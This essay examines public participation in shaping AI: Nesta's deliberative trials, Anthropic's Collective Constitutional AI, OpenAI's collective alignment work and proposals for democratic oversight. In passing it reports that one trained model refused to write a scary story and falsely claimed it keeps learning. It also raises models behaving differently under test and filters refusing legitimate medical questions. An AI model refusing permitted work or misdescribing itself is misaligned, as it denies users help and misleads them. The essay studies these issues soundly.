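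The Consult rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear because Nesta had no comparison group. The information or the discussion may have reassured people. They may also have given kinder answers because their hosts had paid them and given them a pleasant afternoon (they rated their enjoyment at about 9 out of 10). Nesta could have separated these explanations by recruiting more people in the same way, asking some the same questions twice with no session in between, and showing others only the videos.

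Other researchers have used comparison groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (October 2025) compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups. In an earlier deliberative poll run as an experiment, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found that participants became more supportive of AI overall as they learned about particular uses (*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024). This finding makes Nesta's result more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 or 12 points came from the process.

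Trust rose by almost the same amount in both trials, even though participants were far less comfortable with Consult's risks than with those of Magic Notes. If people had been adjusting their trust to the quality of the tool, one might expect a smaller rise after Consult. Perhaps they were responding to being asked for their views. One Consult participant said that the government's asking gave them "a bit of confidence". The samples and starting levels of trust differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

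Nesta wants the process to raise trust. According to Nesta, Peach said when announcing the Magic Notes results that low public support might be stalling the use of AI in social care. There is a decent case for this aim, since people who fear a good tool for mistaken reasons lose a better service, and accurate information helps them.

Participants examined only one tool but then reported more trust in how public bodies use AI generally, although they had learned very little about any other tool. A public body that wants more trust will be tempted to choose tools and videos that produce it. It would be safer to treat higher trust as a by-product, and to judge the process by whether it exposes problems and whether people give a bad tool low ratings. Nesta could test the second by including a tool with known serious faults. The lower ratings for Consult are encouraging because they show that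 participants don't approve of everything equally.

The developers' role raises a similar difficulty. They can usefully correct factual mistakes in the scripts, but they can also comment on how the videos present their product's risks. Staff from i.AI and Beam sit on the project's advisory group too. There is no sign that they distorted the material, but it would be easier to believe the videos were balanced if a disability charity or a social workers' union had the same right to review the scripts.

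### Would riskier tools get the same answer?

Consult and Magic Notes both summarise what people have said and leave the decisions to staff, which participants gave as a reason for approving of them. Administrative Fairness Lab researchers at York Law School likewise found that people were fairly happy with AI note-taking if a human checked the output, and strongly disliked it otherwise, especially in social care. Nesta says Magic Notes would need a new assessment if Beam removed the human check or extended the tool to recommend who should receive care.

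So the high ratings are little evidence of how the public would judge the systems that worried Berditchevskaia and Baeck in 2020, such as software that helps to decide on housing or early release from prison. Deliberation can deal with such cases, since Arnesen's experiment covered refugee placement, welfare-to-work schemes and parole, but Nesta hasn't yet tried its label on anything comparable in the UK. Nesta also relies on developers to volunteer their tools, and those who expect a bad rating have little reason to do so. Nesta planned to assess more tools after December 2025, but its project page still lists only these two.

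The public as a whole is much less favourable towards AI than the workshop participants were. In Nesta's Opinium poll, 41 per cent leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should stay out of the public sector, while 29 per cent thought it could be transformative and wanted it widely adopted. On social care, 29 per cent supported using AI and 34 per cent opposed it. Nesta contrasts these figures with the 83 per cent for Magic Notes to show that learning about a specific tool can change people's views. That may be true, but the questions also differ. Someone may oppose "AI in social care" because they imagine a machine deciding who gets help, but accept a note-taking tool.

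Nesta reports two figures from that poll for public trust in how public sector organisations will use AI. On one page it says that 23 per cent of the public agree they will use it responsibly, and on another that 40 per cent trust them to do so. Neither page includes the question, and the figures may come from different questions or different ways of grouping the answers. Until Nesta publishes the wording, neither figure is a usable baseline for comparing the workshop participants' trust with the public's.

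A majority of poll respondents leaned towards requiring consultation, so the workshop participants were not unusual in wanting a say. 27 per cent wanted consultation while a tool is being tested, and another 28 per cent wanted it after the trial but before the full rollout.

Magic Notes barely met that standard. More than 100 councils were already piloting it when Nesta asked the public, and Great Britain has a little over 200 councils responsible for social care. Several groups objected that the discussion would have meant more before councils decided to use the tool, and one participant said it should have come first "especially when it comes to sensitive information". Pilots can also lead straight to a purchase. The official record for Newcastle City Council lists a pilot of Magic Notes followed by a 12-month contract.

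In response to the complaint, Nesta advised organisations to consult the public before deciding to deploy a tool. Others have since involved the public earlier. In Cambridgeshire, residents first helped to set the selection criteria for a local-government AI programme, according to ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026). At that stage, people can influence which tools a council considers, whereas Nesta's participants could only advise on a tool that many councils already had.

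## Could public participation steer the most capable AI systems?

Each of Berditchevskaia's UK trials asked people about a tool built for one task, but the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are used for many. The same model may explain a school exercise in Kenya and help with a benefits claim in Leeds, so organisers have no obvious group of affected people to invite and no single use to explain. The companies that train these models also shape the specialised tools built on them. Consult ran on a model from OpenAI, and the people who assessed Consult could only ask its developers to look at alternatives.

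Berditchevskaia doesn't seem to have published anything on how to align general-purpose models. Her case for involving people throughout development extends naturally to the companies that make these models, though she hasn't drawn that conclusion herself.

Others have tried to steer AI models through democratic inputs, which are processes that collect public views to shape the rules a model follows. These processes address a different problem from most technical alignment research. A member of OpenAI's Collective Alignment team said in a talk that aligning a superintelligent system with one person would be incredible, but that there is more than one person in the world.

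### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains it partly with a method called Constitutional AI. In the 2023 version, a model produced two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picked the one that better fitted a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Over many prompts, these choices taught the model which answers to prefer. Anthropic's staff wrote the list of principles, which was called the constitution.

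In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write another constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because others had submitted too much nonsense in pilot runs.

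Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

Polis also sorts people by how they vote. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and the researchers scored each statement by its support in both:

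*group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. With 80 per cent agreement in each group, it would score 0.64 and fail. With 95 per cent agreement in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller one, it would score 0.57 and also fail, even though about 83 per cent of all participants supported it. The median score was 0.70, which requires at least 70 per cent support in both groups, so the researchers left out some statements that clear majorities of both groups had backed.

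The researchers kept the top public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they worried that training might fail on a very different document. The cut-off was therefore based on the length of Anthropic's constitution rather than on any theory of consent.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula was stricter, since either group could block a statement, but it protected only the groups that Polis detected. If nine in ten people in each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 and can pass even if everyone else objects.

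The formula also removed the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support in both groups, so the 75 principles of the final constitution don't settle which comes first. The researchers left the model to balance conflicting principles.

### What did the public's model do differently?

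Huang and colleagues trained two small models in the same way, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. The two scored almost the same on knowledge and mathematics tests. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability, which only the public constitution mentioned. Anthropic's earlier account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes this difference as clear but small. It also reports no significant difference in how harmless people found the models, whereas Huang and colleagues later reported a barely significant one in favour of Anthropic's constitution. That gap was 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, so the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

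The models' answers differed more visibly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to take a view. But the public constitution also included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public's model refused to write a scary story. Another principle favoured signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it was "designed to continuously learn", while the other model correctly answered that it wasn't.

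People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary probably weren't thinking about whether it should write ghost stories. Huang and colleagues concede that they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour, and that participants voted without discussing anything with each other. Berditchevskaia's trials were better in both respects, because people learned how a particular tool worked and then argued about it for hours. This is easier with a note-taking tool than with a model that can do almost anything.

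### OpenAI's survey of public views

In 2023, OpenAI began by giving grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to its *Collective Alignment*. In August 2025 it tried its own process on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged examples instead of writing principles. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

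OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Spec and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check by running the same model without the Spec and seeing how far agreement falls.

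OpenAI used an automated method and a researcher's reading of the responses to turn disagreements into new wording. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the new wording was what they had meant.

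### What do the labs do now?

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended behaviour. There is no sign that a public process shaped it. Anthropic's announcement mentions none, though the company says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The acknowledgements list fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026). Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the constitution doesn't mention the 2023 experiment.

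Abiri adds that Anthropic's product side "ignored the evidence" from its researchers. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released.

Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In December 2025 an AI interviewer also asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The results came out in March 2026, two months after the constitution. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company uses such findings to change Claude's behaviour, but the interviewees had no vote on any rule. The interviews also left out people who don't use Claude, though it may still affect them,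 for instance when a social worker or an employer uses it.

OpenAI updates its Model Spec regularly, and OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### How much power did the public have?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for answering this. Their Democracy Levels measure how much authority an organisation has handed to a democratic process:

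| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The organisation decides alone. |
| L1 | Gives advice, on a question the organisation chose and when the organisation wants it. |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, as long as the decision is feasible. |
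| L4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a new model, and binds the organisation. |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run. |

Ovadya and colleagues place the 2023 constitution "arguably" at L1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise came after their paper, but it also fits L1 because OpenAI chose the prompts and its reviewers could reject anything. Anthropic's 2026 constitution looks like L0, since asking selected experts for comments isn't a democratic process. Nesta's assessments of Consult and Magic Notes would also rank at L1 because the developers didn't have to accept the recommendations, although both accepted all of them.

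The levels measure power. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, for example by asking whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. They warn against giving binding power to a poor process. On that view, the scary-story rule is a reason to improve the 2023 process before making its results binding.

### Is advice without power worth having?

Participation-washing means presenting a decision as shared with the public when the public had no real influence on it. Abeba Birhane and colleagues discuss this risk in *Power to the People?* (2022), and the invitation to Anthropic's 2023 exercise shows how easily it arises. Participants read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but they mostly shaped a research model. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so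 the public had the least influence over the rules that neither users nor business customers can override.

Both exercises covered how a chatbot should answer but left out the companies' biggest decisions, such as when to release a more capable model or whether to sell one to an army. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that constitutional language can obscure who holds the power to shape an AI's behaviour. Abiri similarly distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, since a company can explain its rules fully without any authority from the people they affect.

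The best reply is that an organisation can start by asking the public only for advice, as long as it says so and then hands over more power. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies and the public both need practice, and that a public scale makes exaggerated claims easier to expose. They note that Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants if it had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject their principles, which would have taken little extra work. I find this reply convincing about 2023 but much less so about 2026, because Anthropic's most important document now gives the public less authority than its experiment did.

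Some proposals would put the authority elsewhere. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of randomly chosen citizens, with federal contracts as leverage. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a participatory process for models that a state commissions, which at least have a defined public and a public mandate.

### What if people disagree?

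Any method of combining views favours some people over others. Suppose three equally large groups rank the ways a chatbot could respond when someone asks which party to vote for:

- One group prefers a neutral summary, then an opinion, then a refusal.
- Another prefers an opinion, then a refusal, then a summary.
- The last prefers a refusal, then a summary, then an opinion.

Two-thirds prefer a summary to an opinion, two-thirds prefer an opinion to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to a summary, so whichever the company picks, a majority would prefer something else. The problem extends beyond majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

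Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoided the problem of disagreement by keeping what people agreed on. Consensus is a decent basis for a rule, but when people disagree, the company still has to act and decides alone what to do.

Preferences may also be poor evidence of values. OpenAI notes that participants judged answers in isolation, so someone could favour permissive rules on erotica without considering children's safety. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people value. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people concerned.

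One reply is that people can accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. Huang and colleagues take this from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles people widely regard as fair, not one supposedly true moral theory. This reply is good for ordinary disagreements but weaker for people who expect to lose every time. Another is to offer several defaults for people with different values, which OpenAI suggests future models could do. This works for tone or political style, but a default that affects bystanders, such as whether to help make a weapon, can't be a private choice.

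Zhi-Xuan's emphasis on roles fits Berditchevskaia's method quite well, although she hasn't made the connection herself. A group of eight can't settle how a model should behave everywhere, but they could discuss how it should behave when it advises benefit claimants, and their conclusions could bind the agency that uses it. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* also calls for many local judgements instead of one central answer. However, local rules can only adjust what the lab has already built.

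### Can the public keep up?

Members of the public know less than the labs about how models work, and developers may have moved on before a careful consultation ends. OpenAI's exercise had both problems. Its reviewers worried that permissive rules on political content could allow mass manipulation, a risk that nobody can see by ranking answers to one prompt. The sample answers also predated a change in OpenAI's safety training, so they were out of date by the time it published the results. Even the Collective Intelligence Project's researchers doubted that they could have trained a model without close help from Anthropic's developers.

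One partial answer is for the public to set a system's aims and for experts to write the rules that achieve them. Konya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, asked the US public what a chatbot should aim for when people ask about mental health, and found objectives that about 96 per cent supported. Mental health experts then wrote detailed rules to achieve them. An automated grader that used the rules gave ratings that correlated at 0.84 with those of human experts. The public needed no technical knowledge to set the aims, and experts could revise the rules without a new consultation. But aims with such wide support are likely to be broad, which leaves much of the influence with the experts who fill in the details.

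Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if someone invests in better ones. A standing panel could review each major change without recruiting and teaching a new group every time. Its members would gradually become less like the public they came from, so the panel would need to replace them regularly. Some decisions, such as closing a security hole, would still be too urgent to wait for a panel, which could only review them afterwards.

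### Would a right to challenge decisions protect people better?

Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor argue in *Contesting the Public Interest in AI Governance* (2024) that the public needs ways to collectively challenge decisions about AI, including those that harm the public interest without violating any one person's rights. Such challenges have a clear advantage over early consultation because people can point to something that has gone wrong, rather than guess in a survey what might. A body that can overturn a decision also has more power than one that can only comment.

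Today nobody outside the labs can do this for a model's constitution. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, points out that no independent body rules on conflicts over what such documents mean. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* calls for rights and outside supervision. The board hears appeals about posts on Meta's social networks. Ovadya and colleagues rate its binding decisions on individual posts at L4, well above either lab's public consultation, but its broader policy advice at only L1. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

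But a challenge usually comes after the harm, and people can only bring one if they know an AI system affected them and have time to pursue it. Claimants may never learn that a model summarised their case badly. A tribunal also needs rules to apply, and if the company wrote them alone, a fair hearing may only confirm that the company followed its own rules. Involving the public early could produce better rules. Berditchevskaia and her co-authors' framework included complaints and community audits after launch, so her approach has room for both early participation and later challenges. If a lab would accept only one, I'd choose the right to challenge, provided the body hearing the challenges could order changes.

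### Which questions need experts, and which need the public?

Public input has remained advisory, and the people who voted on principles or ranked answers had no access to the labs' inner workings. Specialists have begun to gain such access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its employees. It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

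That difference makes sense for many questions. A vote wouldn't help establish whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. These are factual questions, and answering them takes skill and access to the model.

Suppose a stricter safety filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 95, but refuses 5 of every 100 legitimate medical questions instead of 1. Specialists can measure these rates, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer refusals. The refusals affect patients and nurses, while the danger affects everyone. The public would still depend on specialists to describe the options honestly, and whoever chooses the options has a good deal of control over the answer.

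Ovadya and colleagues think the case for making a decision democratically is strongest when the decision burdens third parties, those people can't opt out, and the stakes justify the expense. How a chatbot handles a political question often meets these conditions only weakly, since a dissatisfied user can try a rival. The safety standard a powerful new model must meet before release meets all three, because an accident or attack could hurt people who have never used the model. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about their chatbots' answers but kept the release decision for themselves.
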